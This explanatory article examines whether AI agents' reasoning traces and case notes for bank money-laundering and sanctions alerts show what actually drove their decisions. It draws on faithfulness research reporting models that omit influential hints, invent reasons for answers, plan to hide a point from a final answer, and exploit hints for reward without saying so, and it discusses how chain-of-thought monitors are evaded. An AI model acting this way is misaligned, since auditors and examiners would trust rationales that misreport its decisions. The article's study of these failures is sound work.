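# Whether an AI agent's logged reasoning reflects how it decided a bank compliance alert

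## How an AI agent decides a compliance alert and what it writes down

The law requires banks to look for money laundering in their customers' transactions and to refuse business to people and organisations under sanctions. Software first flags any activity that fits a rule and any name that resembles one on a sanctions list. Each flag, called an alert, goes to someone who has to close it or escalate it for investigation. That decision is the alert's disposition, and the written reason for it, called the rationale or case note, goes into the case file.

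Some banks now let language models do part of the review of compliance alerts. The models run as agents, which means they gather data with software tools, make or propose a decision over several steps, and write the rationale themselves. An auditor or an examiner from the bank's supervisory authority may read that rationale months later and find it sensible, but a language model can write a sensible rationale even if something other than the reasons it gives led to the decision.

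### Where alerts come from, and why most are false

Transaction monitoring looks for patterns in payments. US bank examiners work from a manual by the FFIEC, a council of bank supervisors. A chapter of it, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* (BSA stands for Bank Secrecy Act), gives examples of the filters banks apply to cash. One filter picks out transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and another picks out series of transactions of about $3,000 each that add up to $30,000 within 15 days. The $10,000 figure matters because US banks must report cash transactions that total more than that in a day, and some people split their cash to stay below it, an offence called structuring.

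A filter checks details such as amounts and dates, and many honest customers make transactions that look unusual on those measures. The manual mentions property sales, inheritances and gifts as examples. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026), a paper on anti-money laundering (AML), cites industry analyses and interviews as evidence that alerts from such filters rarely lead to a report to the authorities, though each one still takes an analyst time and paperwork.

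Almost all sanctions-screening alerts are also false, but for a different reason. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) explains that screening compares the names of hundreds of thousands of customers with those of thousands of listed persons, many of whom have common first names, several aliases, and surnames with more than one spelling in Latin letters. Banks accept the false alerts because they only take up analysts' time, whereas clearing a listed person is a sanctions breach.

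Level-1 analysts clear most alerts. Under the 291-word policy that Huyut wrote for his experiment, an analyst can discount an alert only if they can clearly show that the customer and the listed person are different people. Either the customer's birth date must conflict with every date on the list entry, or the names must be different, not just two spellings of one name. A transposed day and month does not count as a conflict, and a different nationality is not enough on its own. All other alerts go to a level-2 investigator. Money-laundering alerts follow a similar path. One person triages them, another investigates those that remain, and a person or committee makes the final decision on whether the bank files a suspicious activity report.

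### Why banks want agents, and how far they use them

The level-1 step is repetitive and expensive, and involves mostly reading. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested whether language models do the matching better than "fuzzy" algorithms, which score two strings by how closely their characters or words agree. They paired each of 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists with four other strings, ranging from an exact copy through near misses to something unrelated. Large models from four families scored every pair from 0 to 100. On average, the models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true matches. They were also more than ten thousand times slower, taking about three minutes to make 400 comparisons that took the fuzzy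 algorithms seven milliseconds. Sending only the uncertain pairs to a language model cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy.

Those numbers come from a narrow task, though it is easy to see why a compliance department would like them. Another language model, GPT-4o, helped write the near misses, the test set had no names of individuals, and each item was a pair of strings, which is much less information than an alert contains. The models had to return a score, but they did not have to weigh a customer's history against a policy or write a note that someone would later rely on.

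First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), a US bank with assets of $34.6 billion, uses two agents from the vendor Nasdaq Verafin, one for sanctions alerts and one for enhanced due diligence, which is closer scrutiny of riskier customers. According to Nasdaq Verafin's case study *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, the agents halved the time the bank spends on both tasks. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports the same claim from the bank. Both accounts rely on statements by the vendor and its customer. David Dawson, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer, says in the case study that gathering data by hand gave investigators different starting points. In a testimonial on another vendor page, *Agentic AI Workforce*, he adds that documentation is now consistent across every case, which "strengthens our regulatory position".

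So the notes are part of what the bank is buying. *Agentic AI* (Hassouneh, 2025), a post by a Verafin product manager, says the sanctions agent delivers a recommendation of "Acknowledge" or "Review", a summary of the evidence, and pre-filled documentation, "ensuring every decision is defensible". Consistent notes help the people who review them, but an agent could write equally consistent notes that didn't report what had decided the cases.

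It is hard to say how common this is. Nasdaq Verafin (2026) announced in June that more than 650 institutions were using its agents, but did not say how many alerts the agents handle. It also promised an agent for cash-structuring alerts and a setting that lets agents close false positives without human review, both for the third quarter of 2026. The vendor's product page now offers both. But OpenSanctions, which maintains an open database of sanctions targets, writes in *How LLMs are changing screening* that most compliance teams are "still working out whether they want to use LLMs at all".

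### One alert from start to finish

In an invented case, a café owner makes five cash deposits in 12 days, each between $9,200 and $9,500, totaling $46,900. The bank's monitoring system raises an alert for possible structuring. The bank had closed an earlier alert on him as "cash-intensive business". An agent closes the new alert and writes "consistent with seasonal takings" in the file.

The deposits alone do not settle whether the bank must file a report. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), which the US Treasury's financial crimes unit issued jointly with the bank regulators, says that a series of transactions near $10,000 is not in itself enough to require one. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rule. (PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That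 Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher thresholds.) The decision therefore depends largely on why the café has so much cash, and a busy season is an ordinary explanation. The note's short length is also acceptable, since FinCEN does not require banks to document a decision not to report and expects a short statement to be enough in most cases where they choose to.

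The design that Torres and colleagues propose for alert triage shows roughly how an agent arrives at its note. The alert includes the rule that fired, its threshold, the time window, and sometimes a risk score from an upstream model. To retrieve evidence, the agent filters the bank's records by customer, date and type of rule, then ranks what is left with a search by meaning. For the café owner, this might return the recent transactions, his customer profile, a passage of bank policy on cash businesses, and earlier cases with their dispositions. So the model is meant to see the old closure as evidence, along with the deposits.

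Some agents choose their own queries and go round this step many times. *AMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for tracing funds on blockchains, sets the loop out formally. In slightly simplified notation, the model's decision at round *t* is

*a*ₜ = π(*g*, *D*, *H*ₜ₋₁)

where *g* is the written guidance, *D* describes the tools on offer, and *H*ₜ₋₁ is the history so far, starting with the task itself. If the decision is a tool call, the result joins the history and another round begins. The run ends when the model makes no further calls and returns a valid structured result. The function π is simply the language model. Nothing in the formula marks off reasons from the rest of the history, so anything in the history can bear on the decision, whether or not the model ever mentions it.

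Before answering, many current models generate text that works through the case, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. The model then returns a structured result. In the design of Torres and colleagues, this result contains a disposition (dismiss, monitor or escalate), a confidence level, the rationale, the evidence cited for it, and suggested next steps. Huyut's set-up is simpler and has no tools. The model receives the policy, the customer record and the list entry together, and returns assessments of the name and date of birth, a decision and a reason. If a model writes its fields in that order, it writes the decision before the reason.

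A run can leave several records behind, and a bank may keep all of them or only the last.

| Record | What it holds | In the café owner's case |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The alert, the instructions and the documents the model received | Five deposits, his name, any upstream score, the policy text, the earlier closure |
| Tool calls | Each query and its result, in order | A search for past alerts, a request for last year's deposits |
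| Reasoning trace | The text the model generated before its answer | A long working-through of the deposits |
| Reasoning summary | A shortened account that some model vendors return in place of the trace | A paragraph or two |
| Disposition and rationale | The decision and the case note | Close: "consistent with seasonal takings" |

### Correct, grounded, plausible, faithful

A reader who calls the café note good might mean four different things. Two of them come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper that urged researchers not to conflate them. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Compliance work needs two more terms. A statement is grounded if the evidence it cites supports it, and a disposition is correct if it was the right decision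 for that customer.

Some of these can easily hold without the others. Suppose the café's account shows no seasonal pattern. The note is still plausible, since cafés do have seasons, but it is not grounded. Now suppose that takings rose in the same weeks last year and the note cites the figures. The note is now grounded, but it may still be unfaithful. Perhaps the agent found the earlier closure, followed it, and would have closed the alert even without last year's figures. If the owner is honest, closing the alert was correct, whatever led the agent to do it.

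A note can also faithfully record a bad decision. "Closed because we closed the last one" might be exactly why the agent closed an alert on a man who really is structuring his deposits. A reviewer would reject that note but would probably accept "consistent with seasonal takings", so checking notes by reading them favours plausible notes over candid ones. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. They also reject marking explanations against the right answers, because an explanation should work for a model's mistakes too. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. In that case, they suggest, an explanation that is plausible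 but unfaithful may be the worst kind. An examiner with a case file is in much the same position.

They propose judging explanations by degree of faithfulness rather than dismissing them, because any explanation simplifies and perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach. The test is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. For a bank, that would mean knowing for which sorts of alert the agent's notes are reliable, and how often they fail to reflect how it decided. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that a model's decision process cannot be observed directly. Researchers therefore measure faithfulness with proxies, whose results can differ between tasks and models.

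The agent may have closed the café alert because of the seasonal pattern, or because of the earlier closure, the owner's name, or a low score from the upstream model. The last three can all be in the input, but none is in the note. Any of them would be an unstated influence, a factor that changes the decision without appearing among the reasons. Even if nobody can look inside the model, it is meaningful to ask whether the agent would still have closed the alert if the earlier closure were removed from the file and everything else stayed the same.

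The bank has good reason to care which factor decided the alert. If it was the earlier closure, the agent can repeat one analyst's hasty judgement about the same customer for years, giving a new reason each time. If it was the customer's name, the bank is treating customers differently on grounds it would never put in writing. If it was the score, the decision really came from the upstream model, and the bank should worry about that model's validation.

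## How well a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer

If the bank kept the café agent's whole reasoning trace, an examiner could read its long analysis of the deposits as well as the four-word note. The trace is a better explanation than the note only if it shows what led the agent to close the alert. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether language models' written reasoning shows what led to their answers. Their tests use exam questions, arithmetic, medical diagnoses and simulated agents rather than bank alerts, so the results are evidence about models in general.

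Most of these studies use one of two methods. In a hint test, researchers add a cue to the question, find the cases where it changed the model's answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. This can show that the reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer. In an intervention test, researchers keep the question the same, alter the reasoning, and check whether the answer changes. This can show that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. Written reasoning can have either of these faults without the other.

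### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models difficult reasoning problems and biased the prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the worked examples so that the right answers' positions formed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their explanations omitted the bias.

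Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to produce a long trace before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues, tested two of these models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

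Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Each model first answered 498 questions without a hint. Of these, 300 came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. Young then picked one wrong answer to each question at random and asked the question six more times, each time with a different hint pointing to that answer. A hint counted as having influenced the model only if

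*a*(hint) ≠ *a*(base) and *a*(hint) = *a*(target)

A case counts as influenced if the model changed its answer to the one the hint pointed to. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint.

On average, the hints influenced between 20.2% (MiniMax-M2.5) and 44.6% (Qwen3.5-27B) of a model's answers. Young excluded one hint that only reordered the options, since it left no wording to look for, and 10,276 influenced cases remained. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each trace and judged that the reasoning depended on the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not score noticeably higher than smaller ones, but newer models scored higher than older ones in both families where Young compared them.

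The rates also varied with the kind of hint. The table shows them as marked by Claude Sonnet 4 and by a second method, which combines keyword rules with a panel of three other models.

| Hint | What the prompt added | Influenced cases | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
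| Metadata | Tags around the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The consistency hint is the closest to the earlier closure in the café owner's file, and by the stricter marking, models acknowledged it least often. They acknowledged stolen answer keys more often. Young suggests the reason may be training that encourages models to flag ethical violations. If so, that training would not help much with an earlier closure, since there is nothing improper about a bank's own records.

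All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so the models may have reported them more often than they would report helpful hints. Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most alerts are false, so a note that the last alert was closed is usually a helpful hint.

Hint tests also set aside, or count as faithful, cases where the hint did not change the model's answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* found that these made up 67% to 76% of the total, and that many models did not mention the hint in them either. Whether this omission is unfaithful is debatable, since a hint that changed nothing is not a reason for the answer. But it means that traces can look the same to a reader whether or not the hint influenced the answer.

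### How the marking changes the score

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's test and 74.8% of the time in Young's. Young offers three possible reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the two tests used different standards for what counts as an acknowledgement. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), he varies only the standard, marking the same 10,276 traces in three ways. A set of 38 keyword patterns gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. When the panel of three models reviewed the traces the patterns had missed, the rate rose to 82.6%. Marking by Claude Sonnet 4 gave a rate of 69.7%.

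The panel method and Claude Sonnet 4 differed most on Qwen3.5-27B, by 30.6 percentage points. The model scored 98.9% and ranked first of 12 by one method, but scored 68.3% and ranked seventh by the other. *Lie to Me* describes the models' relative rankings as stable across the two methods, which is hard to reconcile with this difference in rank.

Most of the disagreement is about mentions. Keyword rules pass any trace that contains a phrase such as "the professor suggested", while Claude Sonnet 4 was meant to pass only those that used the professor's view as a reason. For the sycophancy hint, 883 traces passed the panel method and failed with Claude Sonnet 4, and only two went the other way. The two methods agreed on 56.5% of the sycophancy cases, but they would have agreed on about 53.7% by chance, given how often each of them passed a trace. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

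κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Young does not claim that any of the three is right, and he had no human labels to check them against. For a bank, the stricter question seems better. If the café agent's trace listed "previous alert closed" among the facts but then argued only from seasonal takings, a keyword search would find the closure, but a reader would still think the agent had decided the case on seasonal takings. The safest conclusion from hint tests is that current models quite often leave out cues that changed their answers. A single percentage for a model means little unless the marking method is reported with it.

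### Changing the reasoning

Intervention tests check whether the answer changes, so they rely less on a person's interpretation of what the reasoning mentions. Lanham and colleagues (2023) ran an early set of these tests on Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, or paraphrased it, then checked whether the final answer changed. The reasoning's effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

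Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, applied the idea to an agent built on GPT-4o. His program reversed the logic of the agent's first reasoning step and ran the agent again from that point. A second model then rated the similarity *S* of the old answer *a* and the new answer *a*\*, on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a sensitivity score of

φ = 1 − *S*(*a*, *a*\*)

A score near 0 means contradicting the reasoning left the answer unchanged. Khanzadeh counts that as a violation and reports rates of 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics.

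This evidence is weak. The paper describes a set of 500 queries but then discusses an audit of 30 traces. The three percentages cannot all come from 30 traces tested once each, because 96% requires at least 23 traces and 92% at least another 12. The score can also count an accurate trace as a violation. In one example, the program made the agent start from a statement denying that people cause global warming, and the agent still gave its usual answer. Khanzadeh writes that the agent often detected the contradiction in a later step and returned to its existing knowledge. A trace that shows this correction accurately records how the agent reached its answer.

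Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, separate these cases. They take a question that a model has answered correctly in at least three written steps and alter one step, for instance by changing a 2 to a 7. They then delete everything after that step and have the model continue from there. They call the result silent bypass if the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the error, self-correction if it points out the error and recovers, and error propagation if it ends with a wrong answer. Error propagation is the outcome that suggests the written text determined the answer. The table shows how often error propagation happened.

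| Model | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma answered 86.5% of the grade-school problems correctly and almost always recovered from a corrupted step without mentioning it. On BIG-Bench Hard, where it answered 57.9% correctly, it followed the corrupted step much more often. The planted errors differed between benchmarks, so Jia and Mu also planted numerical errors in a hard arithmetic task, and 64.5% of those led to a wrong answer. Across all their Gemma runs, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explained, and the type of error accounted for 0.8%.

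The exact rates are less certain than the pattern. Two people labelled a random sample of the Gemma runs and found an error propagation rate of 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. Their rate was still higher on BIG-Bench Hard than on the easier benchmarks. DeepSeek's model, the only one of the three with special training in reasoning, followed errors much less often, and its rate did not rise steadily with difficulty. All three models are small by current standards.

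A model may follow a planted error even if it didn't need the text to reach its answer. Among the exam subjects, Gemma's error rate was highest on "global facts", at 53.7%. Those questions mostly test recall, so a model that is unsure of a fact may accept a confident false statement. Silent bypass also does not prove that the original trace was false. Jia and Mu point out that a model may have solved the problem internally much as its text describes, and can do so again when someone corrupts the text.

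Two experiments from October 2026 more closely resemble an agent's work. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent reads a log that records whether a file is locked, then decides whether to move the file. Researchers replaced the agent's reasoning with text written for a version of the log in which the file was unlocked. The agent then moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases with one small model and 41 of 104 with another. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) paired the prompt from one decision with reasoning from a different one. When about 90% of the other reasoning trace was included, the agent's preferred action matched that reasoning in 68.9% of 396 mismatched pairs.

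So an agent's written reasoning can steer what it does, but it may not contain everything that steered the agent. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) argues that intervention tests in general can show that a model relies on its written reasoning, but not that it relies on nothing else.

### Why the text can mislead without any intent to deceive

It is tempting to read an omitted hint as a lie. There are duller explanations, and they fit the evidence well.

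A model may settle on its answer before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied decisions about whether to call a tool, which agents make all the time. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, which could predict the decision with high confidence before the reasoning began, in some cases before the first word. Pushing the activations towards the opposite decision flipped the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. When the behaviour flipped, the written reasoning often justified the new decision, even though the researchers' intervention had caused it.

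Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes on two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, the probes could predict the final answer long before it became apparent in the text. On difficult science questions, the models' internal answers changed more during the reasoning. Stopping once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, likewise found that models often move from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the trace ends. The later steps don't change the answer's probability, but in a compliance log they would look like any other reasons.

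Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and how it reached its answer. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts and strengthens whatever led to them. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a trace that leaves out a cue gets the same reward as one that mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when this kind of training taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, even though they had not been trained to hide it.

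*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* proposes that a cue can also influence the reasoning gradually, as the model writes it. An agent that has seen the café owner's earlier closure might look at last year's takings before the size of the deposits, and give more weight to an innocent pattern than it otherwise would. Each sentence in its trace could be true even though the earlier closure determined the conclusion.

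Even when writing out reasoning improves a model's answer, the content of that reasoning may not be what helps. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites experiments in which models did better on some reasoning tasks after generating meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. The filler gave them extra computation before answering. Some of the benefit of ordinary reasoning text could also come from this extra computation.

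### When the model needs the written steps

Many researchers think these findings have made people too cynical. The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* accepts that the text does not always reflect what the model did, but argues that people greatly exaggerate the problem. A commenter on a forum post about the Anthropic paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* objected more specifically that the hints were easy enough for a model to use within a single forward pass (one run through the network, which produces one token), whereas a long and difficult chain of reasoning would have to appear in the text.

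There is a theoretical basis for this. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, describe reasoning as a search in which each state depends on the one before:

*s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), …, *s*ₖ = *f*ₖ(*s*ₖ₋₁)

Starting from the input, the model has to choose each step based on the last result and recognise when to stop. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot in general carry out a search whose length depends on the problem. The model can get around this limit by writing down a partial result and using it in the next pass.

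METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models questions that they could not feasibly answer without using a clue. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues similarly argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that on sufficiently hard tasks the text becomes part of the computation, so the model has to reveal its reasoning. They attribute the earlier failures to easy tasks, where the model could work out the answer internally and rationalise it afterwards.

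In a later Google DeepMind paper, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how readable and complete this necessary reasoning is. They had a model grade traces from five reasoning models on legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). They graded only correct answers to difficult questions. All five models scored above 95% on both measures.

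Coverage is useful in a case file, but like grounding, it doesn't guarantee faithfulness. A café trace that compared last year's takings with this year's would get full marks for coverage even if the earlier closure had been the deciding factor.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that omissions of this sort happen on hard tasks too. One of their tasks was to diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records, with ten possible answers. For each fact in a record they estimated three probabilities of a correct diagnosis:

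- *p*₁₁, when the record includes the fact and the model reasons before answering
- *p*₀₁, when they delete the fact and the model reasons before answering
- *p*₁₀, when the record includes the fact but the model has to answer at once

They treat written reasoning as necessary if *p*₁₀ is below 1%. They then calculate

*R* = (*p*₁₁ − *p*₀₁) / *p*₁₁

which is a minimum for the share of correct answers in which the fact played a part. If a model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, *R* is 20%, and at least a fifth of the traces behind its correct answers should give the fact as an influence.

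For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that required reasoning, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never cited either as an influence in its reasoning traces. A judge model decided what counted as citing an influence, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 93% of the time. Sex can be a valid reason for a diagnosis, so the model's only error may have been leaving it out of the trace.

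The team also tested whether the model had factored in these facts at the last moment, separately from its reasoning. They took traces written without the fact, stopped each one where the answer had settled, and inserted the fact into the record while keeping the reasoning fixed. The answer moved by only 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. So most of the influence came in while the model was writing its reasoning, even though the text did not show it, as the nudging account would predict.

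These results can be reconciled with METR's, because a model may need to write out one part of a task but not another. In Bürger and colleagues' example, it might have to write out a conversion of laboratory units but account for the patient's age in a single pass. They expect a trace to become reliable about a factor only when the model must spend many consecutive steps on it, and they think the models very likely had to in the 2025 experiments by Emmons and Jenner's team. This is a hypothesis, and their own tests covered models of up to 31 billion parameters. Their method also yields rates over many runs, so it cannot establish whether a fact influenced a particular diagnosis, and the same would be true of a particular alert.

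### Which side a routine alert falls on

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* recommends judging faithfulness task by task, since a model may rely on its written reasoning to solve one problem but not another. Nobody seems to have published such a test for compliance alerts, so the likely faithfulness of a model's reasoning about them has to be inferred from the kind of work they require.

Much of the level-1 work looks like it needs little reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues contrast reasoning with what they call comprehension, where a strong association is enough. Their example is a question about where someone would go to find people, with "populated areas" among the options. Similarly, a café with a lot of cash suggests "cash-intensive business". Checking whether two birth dates conflict takes about one step. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a review of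 more than 100 papers. The review found that written reasoning helps most on tasks with a strong compositional or symbolic structure, and that in several other settings models do about as well when they answer directly.

Other parts of an alert do need intermediate results. The agent may have to add up deposits, compare them with those from the same weeks last year, or follow money through several accounts. The experiments with locked files and transplanted reasoning suggest that an agent's actions depend on its written reasoning in work like this. An examiner could reasonably expect to find those sums and comparisons in the trace, and could check them.

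Even an agent that needs the trace to do its arithmetic can be influenced by an upstream score, the customer's name, or the word "closed" next to an earlier alert without writing about it. The trace is therefore probably least reliable for routine closures. In a harder case, it may show how the agent did the arithmetic but omit the influence of the earlier closure.

A bank could get a first indication of whether the agent needs its written reasoning by rerunning a sample of alerts with the reasoning switched off. If nearly all the dispositions stayed the same, the agent had not needed the text to reach them. The bank would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models, because difficulty in these experiments depends on the model. If a small model can clear an alert only by writing out the steps, a stronger replacement may clear it without them, but would probably still write a page of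 reasons.

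## Raw reasoning, vendor summaries and the case note

A bank may be unable to run that test, because some of the newest models do not let customers switch the reasoning off. OpenAI rejects requests to do so for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, lists Claude Fable 5.2 among the models that do not accept the "disabled" setting. The bank probably can't read the reasoning either, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw trace and send customers a summary, an encrypted copy or an empty field. An examiner who opens a log entry labelled "reasoning" therefore has to find out whether the text is the model's raw reasoning or a vendor's summary.

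### Four versions of one explanation

In the café owner's case, the model might generate a 3,000-word trace. An early passage says that the bank closed the last alert as "cash-intensive business" and that the new one looks similar. The rest compares the deposits with last year's takings. The vendor returns a three-sentence summary, all about the deposits and the season. The agent's final answer includes a two-sentence rationale that cites seasonal trade. The bank's case system stores the disposition and four words, "consistent with seasonal takings".

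The raw reasoning, the vendor summary and the case note are separate texts with different authors. The model that decides the alert writes the raw reasoning, or trace. It then writes its answer as a new piece of text, which can give different reasons or none. With Anthropic's models, a second model summarizes the trace. The first model never receives that summary, so the summary can't have affected the disposition. The bank produces the case note from the answer. Its software may store one field of the answer and discard the others, and an analyst may reword the note before closing the case.

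The mention of the earlier closure could disappear at any of these steps. The bank can find and fix the fault if its own software dropped the mention, but it has no way of knowing whether the vendor's summariser did.

### What models leave out of their answers

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared how often models mentioned a hint in the trace and in the answer. He used the same hint tests of 12 open-weight models as in *Lie to Me*, filtered slightly differently, leaving 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. He searched the trace and the answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" and "authority" or "stolen" and "leaked".

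| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

A keyword appeared in 87.8% of the traces and 32.8% of the answers. When a trace contained a keyword, the answer had none 63% of the time. Only 48 cases had a keyword in the answer alone, compared with the roughly 422 that Young calculates would have occurred if mentions in the two texts were unrelated.

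The share of cases with a keyword only in the trace varied widely by model. It was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1, but 93.0% for GPT-OSS-120B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a keyword. The share also varied by hint, from 38.7% when a professor had endorsed the answer to 72.2% when the prompt told the model that it had chosen the answer before. The latter hint is the most like the café owner's earlier closure.

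A bank can't apply the 55.4% to its case notes, though, because most of the omissions were in answers with no explanation, and a compliance agent has to fill in a rationale. Young read more than 60 cases and found that models with high rates usually answered with a single letter. The questions were multiple choice, so a letter was a valid answer, but it left no room to mention a professor.

The cases where a model did give reasons are more relevant. One question was about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, and the hint pointed to the wrong answer, that mineral deposits are less likely to form on their catheters. DeepSeek-R1's trace included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported a different option. Its answer followed the hint and gave the reason that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, with fewer minerals. That reason appeared nowhere in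 the trace. On the same question, Step-3.5-Flash cited "the provided answer key" but did not mention that someone had obtained the key without authorisation. On another question, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning included a plan to omit something: "I will not explicitly state 'D is false' in the final reasoning".

These examples show that a model can invent a reason for its answer that played no part in its written reasoning, but not how often this happens. Nobody seems to have counted such cases in compliance work.

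The keyword method misses paraphrases, as Young acknowledges, and it can also count acknowledgements that aren't there. His keywords for the earlier-answer hint were "previously", "prior answer" and "consistent". By that standard, the café note "consistent with seasonal takings" would count as acknowledging the earlier closure. A typical trace ran to more than 4,000 tokens, so many could have contained "consistent" by chance, while a one-letter answer could not. Some of the gap between traces and answers must come from this difference in length. Claude Sonnet 4, which marked more strictly in *Lie to Me*, found far fewer acknowledgements of this hint.

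A smaller problem is that about 6.5% of the responses hit a length limit, which may have cut some off before they mentioned the hint. For Step-3.5-Flash, 27% hit the limit, so its 94.7% is probably somewhat too high.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google send to customers

Young could compare traces with answers because he had both. A bank that uses a leading commercial model through its API gets much less of the trace, according to the current guides from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

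| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Not available | No setting returns it | Not available |
| Summary | Only on request | Only on request for the newest models | Only on request |
| Encrypted reasoning | Yes, by default if OpenAI is not storing the response | Yes, attached to each block of reasoning | Yes, as "thought signatures" |
| Length of the hidden reasoning | Separate token count | Included in the total output the customer pays for | Separate token count |

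The encrypted copy lets the model resume its earlier reasoning when an agent sends back the result of a tool call. A bank can store this copy but can't read it. Keeping it might still be worthwhile, since the vendor could in principle decrypt it for an investigation if it agreed to.

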